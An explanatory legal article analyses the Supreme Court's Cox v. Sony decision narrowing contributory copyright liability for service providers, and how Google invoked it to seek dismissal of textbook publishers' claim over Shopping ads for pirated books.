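# How Google, X and GitHub used the Supreme Court's Cox v. Sony ruling

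## What did the Supreme Court decide in Cox v. Sony?

*Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*, decided by the United States Supreme Court on March 25, 2026, concerns when an online service provider is liable for its users' copyright infringement. Cox sells internet access. Sony and other music companies sued it because some of its subscribers shared pirated songs and Cox kept nearly all of them connected despite repeated complaints. All nine justices ruled for Cox. Seven joined an opinion holding that a service is liable for contributing to its users' infringement only if it induced the infringement or is tailored to it.

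Within weeks of the decision, Google used it against textbook publishers and X, the social network, used it against music publishers, each to end a copyright claim. GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, explained to developers what the ruling meant for code hosting. None of these matters concerned internet access, so how much the ruling helps the three companies depends on the exact terms of the Court's test and on related older law.

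### Three kinds of infringement

Copyright gives the owner of a work the exclusive right to copy, distribute, adapt, and publicly perform or display it. A user who uploads a pirated song to a website where anyone can play it commits direct infringement, because the user has copied and distributed the song without permission. The user is liable even if they honestly thought the song was free to share.

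The song's owner can sue the user, but would often rather sue the website, which is easier to find and better able to pay. The Copyright Act does not expressly make one person liable for another's infringement. Judges created that liability in two forms, which are not always clearly distinct, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress.

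Someone is liable for vicarious infringement if they can supervise the infringer and profit directly from the infringement. The doctrine grew out of an employer's responsibility for employees, and it does not depend on knowledge, so the website could be liable for a song it had never noticed. In *Sony Music Entertainment v. Cox Communications, Incorporated* (2024), the Fourth Circuit opinion that the Supreme Court later reviewed, Judge Rushing explained the limits with two old examples. A landlord who charges a fixed rent and does not supervise the tenant is not liable for what the tenant copies. A dance hall owner who hires a band is liable for the unlicensed songs it plays, because the owner controls the premises and the songs bring in paying customers. Courts have applied the same reasoning to the internet. Napster, the early file-sharing service, profited directly because more pirated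 music attracted more users, and its future revenue depended on their number. America Online did not profit directly, because nobody could show that customers joined or left because of the pirated material in a forum it offered.

Contributory infringement is also liability for another person's infringement, but it depends on fault. For more than fifty years, the usual definition came from *Gershwin Publishing Corp. v. Columbia Artists Management*, which a federal appeals court in New York decided in 1971. Under *Gershwin*, anyone who knows of infringing activity and "induces, causes or materially contributes to" it is liable too. Material contribution, the broadest of the three, meant that knowing of infringement and substantially helping it was enough. If the record company wrote to the website, named the song and the account, and the website kept playing the song to anyone who visited,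 the company had a good claim. Laura Heymann, a law professor who co-wrote an amicus brief in Cox (a brief from someone who is not a party to the case), says in Bloomberg Government's *High Court Should've Done More Than Pick Winner in Copyright Case* (2026) that hundreds of lower courts had relied on *Gershwin*.

Lower courts did not all apply the test the same way. In 2007 the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, held that the operator of a computer system was liable if it actually knew that specific infringing material was available on the system, could take simple measures against it, and did not. That version suited websites and search engines better than the bare *Gershwin* formula because it made clear what they had to do when they received a complaint.

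Congress had by then created a defense in Section 512 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 (DMCA). Its "safe harbors" protect a service from damages for its users' infringement if the service meets certain conditions. To qualify, every service must have a reasonable policy for cutting off repeat infringers, and a website that hosts material must also remove it when it receives a takedown notice, the copyright owner's formal request under the Act. The safe harbors are optional, and failing to meet their conditions does not in itself make a service liable.

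### Four precedents

The Supreme Court had addressed the subject only a few times. In a 1911 case, the Kalem Company had filmed *Ben Hur* without permission from the novel's publisher and sold the film to distributors, and theaters then showed it. The Court held Kalem liable for those showings because it had advertised the film for that use. The Court also cautioned that a seller of ordinary goods does not become an accomplice just because the seller knows a buyer may misuse them and is indifferent to it.

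Sony, which sued Cox, was the defendant in *Sony Corp. of America v. Universal City Studios* (1984). Universal and Disney sued it for selling the Betamax, the first home videocassette recorder, which viewers used to copy television programs. The Court borrowed a rule from patent law and held, five to four, that selling copying equipment is not contributory infringement as long as the equipment is "capable of substantial noninfringing uses." It found two such uses, both forms of recording a program to watch later. Some broadcasters did not object to this, as the children's television host Fred Rogers and representatives of the four big sports leagues testified. Where the owners did object, the Court held that the recording was fair use, which copyright law permits without the owner's consent.

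In *Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer Studios v. Grokster* (2005), the Court ruled against Grokster and StreamCast, two companies that gave away software for sharing files directly between users. Most of the files shared were pirated, but the software also had lawful uses, and the companies relied on the Betamax ruling. The Court said that ruling only barred judges from inferring unlawful intent from a product's design and distribution alone. Here there was also evidence that the companies had courted former Napster users, had not tried to filter out infringing files, and earned more from advertising the more people used the software. The justices held that anyone who distributes a device with the aim of promoting infringement, as shown by clear expression or other affirmative steps, is liable for the resulting infringement by users. They added in a footnote that failing to filter would not have been enough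 without other evidence of intent.

In *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), a case outside copyright law, the plaintiffs alleged that social media companies had aided and abetted terrorism because the Islamic State group used their platforms and the companies did little to prevent it. According to the Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Finds Tech Companies Not Liable for Terrorism*, the justices unanimously read the Antiterrorism Act to require conscious and culpable participation and found none in those allegations. When Cox Communications asked the Supreme Court to review the judgment against it, in its *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2024), the company argued that the judgment conflicted with both *Taamneh* and *Grokster*.

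### The case against Cox

The plaintiffs were record companies and music publishers belonging to the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA). The RIAA had hired an anti-piracy firm, MarkMonitor, to watch file-sharing networks. MarkMonitor could see the internet address from which someone shared a song, but only the internet provider could match that address to a customer. MarkMonitor therefore sent notices to the provider, including 163,148 to Cox during 2013 and 2014.

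Cox had a thirteen-strike policy. It took no action on the first complaint about a subscriber, responded to later ones with email warnings and temporary suspensions, and terminated the account only as a last step. If it later reinstated the subscriber, it restarted the count. It also capped the number of notices it would accept from the RIAA, eventually at 600 a day. Over the two years, Cox terminated 32 subscribers for breaking its acceptable use policy and more than 600,000 for not paying. In one internal message, the writer said a customer would "likely fail again" but favored giving him another chance and noted that he paid $317.63 a month.

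Cox Communications gave the Supreme Court a different account, based on its own figures. It said that fewer than 1 percent of its subscribers had swapped infringing music, and that its warnings had got 95 percent of those to stop. To be safe from liability, it argued, it would have had to cut off 57,000 connections, including those serving whole households, hospitals, universities and smaller internet providers with thousands of customers of their own. The point about shared connections later mattered to two of the justices.

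The music companies sued in 2018. That year, in a different music company's suit, the appeals court ruled that Cox had been too lenient with repeat infringers to qualify for the safe harbor, so Cox had to defend itself under infringement law alone. After a twelve-day trial, a jury in Alexandria, Virginia, found Cox liable for contributory and vicarious infringement of 10,017 works. It also found the infringement willful and awarded $1 billion. The verdict came in 2019 (Stohr, 2026, *Cox Wins US Court Ruling Curbing Music Copyright Suits*).

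The award reached $1 billion because copyright owners can seek statutory damages, which don't require proof of loss. The jury sets an amount for each work infringed, regardless of how many times it was copied or downloaded. The amount is ordinarily between $750 and $30,000 per work, but can be up to $150,000 if the infringement was willful. For 10,017 works, the minimum was about $7.5 million, the ordinary maximum about $300 million, and the maximum for willful infringement about $1.5 billion. The jury's award came to $99,830.29 per work, roughly two thirds of the willful maximum and more than three times the ordinary maximum. A service with millions of users can therefore face damages that grow with the number of works a plaintiff lists, regardless of the harm.

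In February 2024 the Fourth Circuit threw out the finding of vicarious infringement because subscribers paid Cox a flat monthly fee whatever they did online. The plaintiffs had pointed out that file sharing made up about 13 percent of traffic on the network and that over 99 percent of the sharing was infringing, but the judges held that this did not show anyone had bought internet access from Cox in order to infringe. They upheld the finding of contributory infringement, reasoning that the doctrine covers supplying a product with knowledge that the recipient will use it to infringe. They compared this to lending a hammer to a friend you know plans to break into a cash machine. Since the jury had set one sum for both kinds of infringement, the judges also canceled the $1 billion award and ordered a new trial on damages. The Supreme Court still had to decide whether Cox was liable for contributory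 infringement, the basis for any new award.

Both sides asked the Supreme Court for review. The justices declined to hear the music companies' appeal on vicarious infringement but agreed to hear Cox's appeal on contributory infringement. According to the docket in SCOTUSblog's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026), Google, X and other technology companies filed amicus briefs before the argument on December 1, 2025, where a lawyer for the federal government supported Cox.

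### Justice Thomas's test

Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for seven justices, in ten pages, four of them on the facts and history of the case. The law professor Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, quotes the central passages. Everything in them depends on a single question, whether the provider intended its service to be used for infringement, and Thomas allowed only two ways of proving that it did. A court that follows him can proceed in this order:

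1. Has a user directly infringed? Without direct infringement there is nothing for the provider to contribute to.
2. Did the provider induce the infringement, that is, actively encourage it through specific acts? Grokster did so when it marketed its software as a tool for piracy. If the answer is yes, the provider is liable.
3. If it did not, is the service tailored to infringement? It is if nobody could put it to a lawful use of any real size or commercial weight. The provider of such a service is liable even though it never encouraged anyone.
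4. If the answer to both is no, the claim of contributory infringement fails, however much the provider knew.

Cox was clearly not liable under this test. The music companies had no evidence that it promoted its service for infringement, and its warnings, suspensions and few terminations suggested that it discouraged infringement. Internet access also has many lawful uses. Thomas cited the caution from the *Ben Hur* case and the footnote in *Grokster* to show that knowledge alone does not establish intent. The music companies also argued that Congress would not have created a safe harbor for access providers unless they could be liable for keeping infringers connected. Thomas replied that the safe harbor only adds defenses, and that under the DMCA's terms, failing to qualify for it does not count against a provider's other defenses.

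If a court applies the test as written to the website in the earlier example, the record company's letter is almost useless as proof of contributory infringement. The company would need evidence such as an advertisement inviting people to hear pirated music on the site, or proof that the site had no significant lawful use.

PBS News' *Supreme Court sides with Cox in copyright battle with record labels* quoted RIAA chairman Mitch Glazier, who protested that the verdict had rested on overwhelming evidence that Cox "knowingly facilitated theft." His protest fairly describes the test the lower courts had used, but under the new test Cox wins even if his claim is entirely accurate. Bloomberg Law's *Case* (2026) reported on June 1 that the appeals court had sent the case back for judgment in Cox's favor.

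Inducement and the lack of lawful uses were both familiar grounds for liability, but the Court now made them the only grounds. Thomas reasoned that Congress usually says so when it wants to make one person liable for another's wrong. Because the Copyright Act has no such provision, he concluded that the Court should not go beyond the grounds its precedents had already recognized. He noted that the patent statute lists the same two grounds.

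Ochoa finds this reasoning thin. In *Grokster* the Court had expressly preserved other rules of fault-based liability from the common law, the body of law that judges develop case by case. For the "tailored" ground, Thomas cited a separate opinion by Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg in *Grokster*. She wrote for three justices, did not use that word, and did not suggest that there were no other grounds for liability. Ochoa's strongest objection is that Thomas applied a rule for products to a service without explaining why. Once Sony had sold a Betamax, it had no further dealings with the buyer and no way to learn who was using it to infringe. Cox dealt with its subscribers every month and had notices about particular accounts. A rule that makes good sense for the seller of a machine does not obviously settle what a company should do about a customer it can identify and disconnect.

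Heymann thinks the outcome is correct, but complains in her Bloomberg Government article that the majority never mentions *Gershwin*, leaving lower courts to work out whether they may still cite it. The omission probably matters less than she fears, because Thomas expressly disapproved the appeals court's rule that supplying a product with knowledge of the recipient's infringing purpose is enough for liability, and that rule was *Gershwin* applied to an internet provider. The Congressional Research Service accordingly reads the decision as rejecting every ground of contributory liability beyond the two.

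### Justice Sotomayor's separate opinion

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but disagreed with the closed list of grounds for liability. She read the Betamax and *Grokster* cases as identifying two grounds while leaving room for others already recognized in common law. In particular, she would have kept aiding and abetting, which requires that a defendant help someone commit a wrong, intending it to succeed. She relied on *Taamneh* for the need for an affirmative act done with that purpose. But she accepted that a court can sometimes infer the intent from knowledge, when a person acts knowing that a harmful result is certain, or substantially certain, to follow.

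In Sotomayor's view, Cox was not liable because it did not know enough about who was infringing. Supplying a connection is not culpable in itself, since most internet traffic is lawful, and a notice identified only the connection. She gave the example of a family home that has drawn three notices. Cox might be substantially certain that someone would use the connection to infringe again, but it could not tell which member of the household was responsible, or whether it was a neighbor with the Wi-Fi password. The same problem arises on a larger scale with university housing, hospitals, military bases and the regional providers that buy access from Cox.

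The Fourth Circuit had also asked whether Cox was substantially certain of further infringement, and had ruled against Cox. But it refused to consider whether notices about past conduct prove what a subscriber will do next, because Cox had not made that argument at trial. Sotomayor's opinion is therefore the only one in the case that closely examines what an access provider learns from receiving many notices.

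In *Justices reject billion-dollar judgment for copyright infringement by internet service provider*, Mann calls the disagreement among the justices narrow. It is narrow for access providers, which win under either view, but it could decide a case against a website. A takedown notice to a host names a particular file, and the host can see which account posted it, which largely removes the doubt about whether a household member or neighbor was responsible. If the host leaves a song up, it can be almost certain that the next visitor who clicks will hear it. A copyright owner could build an aiding-and-abetting claim on those facts, though it would still have to show an affirmative act and not just a failure to respond. Under Thomas's test, the same facts would not establish liability without inducement or a service tailored to infringement. Sotomayor also warned that the majority's rule would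 make the safe harbor obsolete.

### Services that host, rank or advertise

Cox carried its subscribers' data but did not store the songs or help anyone find them. Thomas nevertheless framed his test for "the provider of a service," without limiting it to internet access, and he drew it from cases about a recording machine and a file-sharing program. The Congressional Research Service expects the decision to make suits harder to win against social media sites, online marketplaces and companies whose AI tools generate infringing material at a user's request. *Getting Online Copyright Right*, a law review article that approves of the result, describes the holding more narrowly, as protecting a provider that only transmits data from one point to another. The wording of the test favors the broad reading, but a judge reluctant to adopt it might be able to distinguish a website from an internet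 provider on the facts.

Ochoa points out that a host can also face a claim of direct infringement under a test the Ninth Circuit uses, because the host's own computers store the song and send it out. Lack of bad intent is no defense to such a claim.

Ranking raises the question of what counts as actively encouraging infringement. A search engine that sorts every result by the same formula closely resembles Cox, even if a pirated copy appears near the top. It would resemble Grokster if its staff compiled a page of new albums to download for free. Many recommendation systems fall between these two cases, and the Cox decision gives no example of one. The music companies had pointed out that Cox advertised its speeds by how quickly a user could download songs, but the majority saw no evidence that Cox marketed its service for infringement. An advertisement therefore probably has to do more than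 promote a feature that also appeals to pirates.

The ruling is even harder to apply to advertising when the infringer is the one buying the ads. A company that sells a pirate an ad for pirated goods is promoting those goods in the ordinary sense of the word, even if it treats all advertisers alike and does not want anyone to infringe. The case did not require the justices to consider whether such a sale is a specific act of encouragement. Advertising revenue is also relevant to vicarious infringement, which the Court did not address. Ochoa expects some lower courts to find that services funded by advertising profit directly from what their users post.

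The answer to Thomas's third question, whether the service has substantial noninfringing uses, may depend on how "the service" is defined. Cox had one relevant product. A company that runs a search engine, a shopping site and an advertising business can point to the lawful uses of the whole, while a plaintiff will want to examine only the feature through which the infringing copies were sold.

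## How did Google use the ruling against the textbook publishers?

Cengage Learning, Macmillan Learning, Elsevier and McGraw Hill sued Google on June 5, 2024, in federal court in Manhattan over one feature, the product ads on Google Shopping. The publishers accuse Google of running ads for pirated copies of their textbooks, even after they had reported the ads. On April 17, 2026, just over three weeks after the Cox decision, Google asked the judge, Jennifer Rochon, to end the one copyright claim still in the case. Google's motion does not challenge the publishers' trademark claim.

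### How Google makes a Shopping ad

Someone who searches Google for a textbook gets ordinary search results, text ads and Shopping ads. A Shopping ad has a photo of the product, its title and price, and the name of the store. The publishers explain how Google produces one in Cengage Learning's *Complaint* (2024), relying mostly on Google's own help pages:

1. A merchant opens an account with Merchant Center, Google's service for sellers, and supplies a business name, an address and a verified phone number. Google confirms that the merchant owns the website it wants to advertise, and reviews the products and pages on it.
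2. The merchant sends Google a product feed, which is a list with information about what it sells. Google builds the ads from the feed. One help page tells merchants that "you don't need to create the ads yourself."
3. When someone searches, Google picks out the ads it considers relevant to the search and to that user.
4. Google ranks paid ads by the merchant's bid and by "ad quality," which includes Google's assessment of the website behind the ad. It also runs free ads, which appear below the paid ones on the Shopping tab, and ranks those by relevance.
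5. If the user clicks, the ad leads to the merchant's page, where any sale takes place. For a paid ad, the merchant owes Google money for the click.

Google sets the price of a click by auction. The full formula is more complicated, but the winner pays roughly what it takes to beat the next bid. Suppose one authorized bookseller bids $1.00 and another bids 40 cents. The first pays a little over 40 cents. If a pirate joins in and bids 80 cents, the first bookseller still wins but pays a little over 80 cents. Google earns about 40 cents more from that click, even if nobody clicks the pirate's ad. Google holds a separate auction for each position on the page, so this can happen several times in one search.

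Google describes its role more modestly. *Google Can Assert a DMCA 512(d) Defense*, by the law professor Goldman, quotes a pleading in which the company said that it "does not determine the content of the merchants' advertisements" and gets no revenue from their sales. The two accounts are largely compatible. The merchant supplies the facts about the product, and Google assembles the ad, chooses who sees it and decides where it goes. The parties disagree about whether this makes Google or the merchant the advertiser.

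### Pirate sellers, notices and the ebook ban

Cengage Learning and the other publishers gave the example of a search for *Anatomy and Physiology*, a McGraw Hill textbook. They allege that every paid ad was from a pirate seller, with store names such as Cheapbok and Biz Ninjas. McGraw Hill and other legitimate sellers appeared only further down, among the ordinary results. The ads showed photos of the publishers' covers and led to pages selling digital copies at a fraction of the normal price. Some sellers also offered test banks and solutions manuals, which the publishers provide to instructors and do not want students to have.

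On this account, the sellers who distribute the copies and the students who download them directly infringe. Google does neither. The publishers complain that students would not otherwise find these sellers, whose sites rarely appear in the first several pages of ordinary results.

The publishers began sending Google notices on June 11, 2021, and had sent hundreds by the time they sued. The notices listed the web addresses of the ads and of the pages behind them. They say that Google received at least 56 notices in 15 months about a site called testbank23.com, covering at least 2,596 ads, and was still running ads for it. One ad for a calculus solutions manual drew nine notices, of which Google ignored at least the first eight. When the publishers reported the same ads again, Google warned that it might treat duplicate requests as unfounded and stop reviewing their notices for up to 180 days.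 After 22 notices about zestudion.com, Google began running ads for zestudion.net, which had the same email address.

The publishers had first sued the pirates themselves, in a series of cases from 2019 on against the operators of 130 websites that relied on Google's Shopping ads. The courts issued injunctions, and Google received copies. According to the publishers, Google kept running ads for some of the sellers named in the injunctions. Many of the sellers are abroad, in countries such as Vietnam and Morocco, where an American judgment is hard to enforce.

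Google banned ebook ads from Shopping in 2021, citing piracy, according to TorrentFreak's *Publishers*. The policy covers any ad that gives an ebook price or leads to a page selling only a digital book, except audiobooks. The publishers say the ban kept them and their licensed distributors out while pirates continued to advertise. A student looking for a printed textbook would therefore see cheap pirated ebooks but no licensed ones. The publishers also say that they told Google about this repeatedly, and that Google discussed reversing the policy but never did.

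They have not explained publicly how the pirates got past the ban. A ban like this may mostly stop sellers who describe their products honestly. If so, Google was careless or easily fooled, which is very different from wanting the pirates' business.

Under the law in 2024, the publishers had a promising contributory infringement claim. *Gershwin* came from the appeals court that reviews Judge Rochon's decisions, and the publishers had alleged that Google knew about the infringement in detail and substantially helped it.

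### How the suit shrank

The publishers first brought four claims: contributory infringement, vicarious infringement, trademark infringement, and deceptive practices under New York's consumer protection law. In August 2024 Google asked Rochon to dismiss every claim except contributory infringement, which it said it would fight later. She ruled on June 4, 2025.

Judge Rochon sided with Google on vicarious infringement. The publishers had argued that Google could supervise the pirates because it could remove their ads and close their accounts, and that it profited from clicks and higher auction prices. But the sellers make and deliver the copies on their own websites. *Judge Dismisses Part of Academic Publishers’ Suit Against Google* (Hershberger, 2025) quotes Rochon's finding that Google "exercises no control" over those sites. In her view, the ability to remove an ad was not enough, even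 if removal might make a site almost impossible to find. Because the claim required control, it failed regardless of how much Google earned.

Rochon also dismissed the New York claim because federal copyright law overrides it. She kept the trademark claim, which concerns the publishers' names and logos on the textbook covers in the ads. Google had argued that the sellers supplied those images and that its software generated the ads automatically. MediaPost's *Google Must Face Trademark Suit Over Ads For Pirated Books* reports that she compared Google to a telephone directory that prints an infringing ad which another business has designed. She reasoned that Google could be liable because telephone directories could be liable for such ads, but added that the degree of automation might still matter at a later stage.

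Goldman told MediaPost that Rochon's ruling was not necessarily a big win for Google, because the contributory claim exposed it to the same copyright damages as the vicarious claim Rochon had dismissed. Google's best chance of avoiding those damages soon came on June 30, 2025, when the Supreme Court agreed to hear Cox. Ten days later, in *Letter Motion for Stay Pending Supreme Court’s Decision in Cox*, Google's lawyer Damle (2025) asked Rochon to pause the case. He called the publishers' theory "identical" to the music companies' theory against Cox, because both groups blamed a company for continuing to serve customers after it had received notices about them.

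Rochon refused on August 22. According to Bloomberg Law's *Google Can’t Halt Fake Textbook Case Until High Court Cox Ruling* (2025), she reasoned that the justices might well change the law on liability, but that would not change which documents were relevant. Google could ask again after discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over evidence. Her refusal gave the publishers seven more months to collect Google's documents before the Supreme Court ruled. This helped them because they needed evidence of intent far more after the ruling than before it.

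Meanwhile, the two sides fought over evidence, and by Goldman's count the case produced nearly 500 docket entries in less than two years. In late October 2025, Rochon struck Google's argument that copyright law also overrides the trademark claim. A trial was due in 2026, according to *Google can’t shake publishers’ US trademark claims on copyright preemption grounds* (Ritti, 2025).

After the Cox decision, Google dropped its DMCA safe harbor defense and, without waiting for trial, filed a motion for partial judgment on the pleadings. This means Google asked the judge to rule based only on the complaint and answer, without weighing evidence. The motion is partial because Google seeks judgment only on contributory infringement.

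### Did Google encourage the infringement?

The first way to prove intent under Cox is inducement, which Google says the publishers never alleged. In its motion, quoted in TorrentFreak's *Google Uses Cox Ruling to Kill Last Copyright Claim in Textbook Piracy*, Google points out that the word "induce" does not appear in the complaint in any form. Google argues that the publishers instead alleged that it kept running ads for merchants it knew were advertising pirated books, and that this "is precisely the theory that Cox rejected."

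That is a fair description of much of the case. Cengage Learning and the other publishers filed their original complaint in 2024, when *Gershwin* was still the usual standard. They wrote that continuing to advertise known infringing activity, and to do business with known repeat infringers, "violates the law." Sony made much the same argument in Cox and lost, though its argument concerned internet connections instead of advertising.

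Google's point about the missing word is weaker. Federal judges look more at the facts in a complaint than at what the plaintiff calls the theory. The publishers' original complaint, since amended, also alleged that Google "facilitated, encouraged, and materially contributed to" the infringement. The Supreme Court uses "inducement" to mean active encouragement. The publishers also alleged that the ads were "specifically designed to entice users" to buy pirated copies, and that Google acted intentionally. This wording would not be enough without supporting facts, but it makes it harder for Google to say that the publishers invented the theory after Cox.

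In their opposition brief, filed in May 2026, the publishers accept the Supreme Court's test and argue that they meet it. According to TorrentFreak, their core argument is that for each of 7,359 textbooks, Google created an ad for a pirated copy, put it at the top of the search results, aimed it at users likely to click, and linked it to a site that delivered the book. The publishers call Google "a sophisticated ad agency at scale," unlike a bulletin board such as Craigslist, where users post their own listings.

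Running ads for pirated textbooks is much closer to inducement than anything the music companies had against Cox. An ad for a pirated calculus textbook promotes the pirated book itself, while Cox had advertised only fast downloads. The Court's oldest example of inducement is also advertising, by Kalem for its film *Ben Hur*.

Google responds that its platform is largely automated and neutral about content. Its software builds and targets ads for pirated textbooks the same way it does ads for garden hoses, so nothing in the process aims at infringement. Kalem also chose its own message, whereas the pirate sellers provide the title, price and picture that Google uses. Rochon's comparison with a telephone directory could help either side. She treated Google as the publisher of the ad, a larger role than Cox had, but she described the ad as one that another business had designed, which could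 mean that the merchant encouraged the infringement and Google only provided space for the ad.

The publishers respond that people at Google still make some of the decisions. The most important factual question on inducement is probably how much those people decide and what they knew when they made their decisions.

The publishers also rely on the notices, which limit their claim to ads that Google knew about. If building and targeting an ad were enough for inducement, Google would be inducing infringement the first time its software ran any ad for an infringing product, before anyone had complained. Courts are unlikely to want that result. But the notices also make the claim look more like the one the Supreme Court rejected. Google's threat to stop reviewing the publishers' notices is not much better evidence of intent, since Cox capped the number of notices it would accept and still won.

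The publishers' best reply is that knowledge alone cannot prove intent but can still show the purpose of an act. Cox knew about its infringing subscribers and only left their connections running. The publishers say Google selected a pirate's ad each time a student searched and placed it where the student would see it. This part of the motion may well depend on whether that counts as a series of specific acts or as one long failure to stop serving a customer. The facts support calling it a series of acts better than they would have in the music companies' case against Cox, though a judge who sees Google's software as the equivalent of Cox's network could reasonably disagree.

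The publishers also treat the ebook ban as a specific act of encouragement. They say in their brief that Google knew it was "blocking ads for legitimate ebooks, but running ads for pirated ebooks." This goes beyond the failure to filter that the *Grokster* footnote excuses, because by their account Google enforced a rule against the pirates' only lawful competitors.

The ban is still weak evidence that Google wanted to promote piracy. Google adopted it to reduce piracy, and even Cox's lenient measures against infringers counted in Cox's favor. The ban also cost Google whatever the publishers would have paid to advertise their ebooks, money that a company trying to profit from infringement had little reason to turn away. The publishers' argument becomes stronger only if Google kept the ban after understanding its effect because it preferred that effect, and so far they have given no public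 evidence of such a preference.

Some details in the original complaint may be more useful to the publishers. A search for Elsevier's *Atlas of Human Anatomy* brought up no pirate ads at first, but clicking a button Google offered to add "PDF" to the search brought up two. The publishers say that they rarely, if ever, sell textbooks as PDFs and that Google knows this. A price comparison tool put a bold "SALE" label on a pirate's offer, and some pirate ads had a label stating that Google had verified the advertiser's identity. These features, which Google added, made pirated copies easier to find or more tempting to buy. Google can answer that they work the same way for every product, and that many people want PDFs for lawful reasons.

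### The platform or the single ad

The second way to prove intent is to show that the service is tailored to infringement. Google addresses this only briefly, writing that "the Shopping platform plainly has noninfringing uses," which nobody disputes. The publishers reply that the test should be applied to the specific ads for pirated books that they are suing over, not to the whole platform. They say that each of those ads had no lawful use, and that it is no defense that Google also advertises "fishing-poles and garden-hoses."

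Both sides are right about the thing they have chosen to examine, so the choice determines the result. There are also possibilities between the two:

| What the judge examines | Lawful uses | Likely result on tailoring |
|---|---|---|
| The whole Shopping platform | Ads for lawful products of every kind | Google wins |
| Shopping ads for textbooks | Ads for authorized printed copies | Google probably wins |
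| Shopping ads for standalone ebooks | Few or none, if the ban stopped only honest sellers | Uncertain |
| One ad for one pirated textbook | None | The publishers win |

The wording of the Cox opinion favors Google. Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers’ Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement* quotes the requirement that a defendant "sold a service tailored to infringement." A service is ordinarily something a company offers to its customers in general. The Court has also considered products and services as a whole. It asked whether people could use a Betamax lawfully, although a single unauthorized recording made for a private film library might have had no lawful use. In Cox it considered internet access, although the transfer of a pirated song has no lawful use.

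Those examples show the main problem with the publishers' argument, which is that any service looks tailored to infringement if one examines only its infringing uses. The same reasoning would apply to a single pirated video on a video site or a single counterfeit listing on a marketplace. It would also make a company liable for infringement it didn't know about, because the tailoring ground does not require knowledge. The publishers avoid that extreme by saying that Google "knowingly" ran ads for "known pirate sellers." But liability for knowingly helping with a particular infringing item is very close to material contribution, which Cox abolished. A judge who ruled for the publishers on this ground would have to explain how the ruling did not restore the old rule.

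The publishers, however, have a good argument based on the rule's purpose. The Betamax rule protects the lawful uses that would end if a court stopped sales of the product, and cutting off whole households' internet access raised a similar concern in Cox. Removing an ad for a pirated textbook deprives nobody of anything lawful, because Google Shopping would still carry ads for the authentic textbook and for other products, such as fishing poles. Google also sells its advertising in very small units, with a separate auction for each position and a charge for each click, so examining a single ad is not entirely artificial.

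Treating standalone ebook ads as a separate service is perhaps the most interesting possibility. They form a recognizable category, so a court could judge them as a group without treating every infringing item as its own service. If Google's ban excluded all the honest sellers, the remaining ads could be almost entirely for pirated books. The publishers would then be using Google's anti-piracy policy to prove that this part of its business had no significant lawful use. Google's obvious reply would be that it does not offer ads for ebooks at all. It would be odd to find that a company had sold a service for infringement when its own rules prohibited that service.

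According to TorrentFreak, the publishers' brief focuses on the individual ad, but they still argue that Google served ads for known pirates, "thereby inducing infringement." Their tailoring argument thus depends heavily on what each ad encouraged people to do. If Rochon accepts that the ads induced infringement, the publishers can win on that ground and do not need the tailoring argument. Otherwise, she is unlikely to let them win merely by calling each ad a service.

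### Deciding from the complaint alone

Google's choice of motion affects which of these arguments Rochon can use. Under Rule 12(c) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a party may ask for judgment on the pleadings after both sides have filed them, but early enough not to delay the trial. The judge in *TD Ameritrade, et al. v. Matthews* (2021), another copyright case, in the US District Court for the District of Alaska, stated the usual standard, which is that the party wins if no important fact is in dispute and the law entitles it to win. At this stage, a judge accepts the plaintiff's factual allegations as true. Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* notes that several of the first judges to apply Cox did so on motions that also require this.

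Rochon therefore has to assume that Google received the notices, left ads up and built new ones for the same sellers. She does not have to accept the publishers' legal conclusion that this amounts to inducement. She can consider the complaint, Google's answer and any documents the complaint relies on, but she cannot settle a factual disagreement in Google's favor just because Google denies an allegation.

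Google has an easier argument on tailoring than on inducement. It can win on tailoring from the publishers' own complaint, which includes a picture of Shopping results with an authorized McGraw Hill ad, so they can hardly deny that the platform has lawful uses. On inducement, Google's best argument is that a neutral, automated system produced the ads. But if the publishers have plausibly alleged that Google took a more active part, the extent of automation is a matter for later evidence, as Rochon said about the trademark claim. Google therefore has to show that the inducement claim would fail even if the publishers are right about how the ads were produced.

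Much of the publishers' opposition brief is redacted in the public version. TorrentFreak takes this as a sign that the publishers have more evidence than the public can see, which seems likely after so much discovery. The judge can read the redacted passages, but the type of motion limits how she can use them. Even a damaging internal email cannot fill a gap in the complaint if the publishers did not allege what it shows. Rochon could turn the motion into one for summary judgment, in which judges consider evidence, but she would first have to give both sides a reasonable chance to present theirs.

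The hidden material could still help the publishers get permission to amend. Federal judges are supposed to grant it freely when justice requires, but a plaintiff who has missed the court's deadline for amendments must usually show good cause and reasonable diligence. The publishers have a fairly good excuse, because until March 25, 2026, they could win without proving inducement. Google can answer that courts have recognized inducement as a ground since *Grokster* in 2005, and that the publishers had already amended the complaint twice.

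Permission would not help the publishers much if they only added the word "induce." They would need facts about Google's purpose, such as messages in which employees decided to keep a pirate's ads because they wanted the ads to succeed. Evidence that employees cared more about revenue than about piracy probably would not be enough, since the music companies had a similar internal message from Cox and still lost.

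Rochon does not appear to have ruled on the motion. Law360's list of its stories on the case, *Cengage Learning, Inc. et al v. Google LLC*, runs to June 10, 2026, and includes none about a decision. In a similar dispute, a federal judge in Ohio has meanwhile thrown out a T-shirt seller's claims that Google had advertised infringing shirts, according to Law360's *Google Beats T-Shirt Co.'s Suit, Amazon Still Facing IP Claims*.

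### What the claim could cost

Google wants to get rid of this claim before trial because it covers so many textbooks. At the statutory maximum of $150,000 per work for willful infringement, damages for 7,359 works would be $1,103,850,000, slightly more than the verdict against Cox. The publishers' complaint named no sum and asked for damages "up to the maximum provided by law." To receive the full amount, they would have to prove that every work was infringed, persuade a jury that Google acted willfully, and win the maximum award for each work. Without willfulness, damages for the same works would ordinarily range from about $5.5 million to about $221 million.

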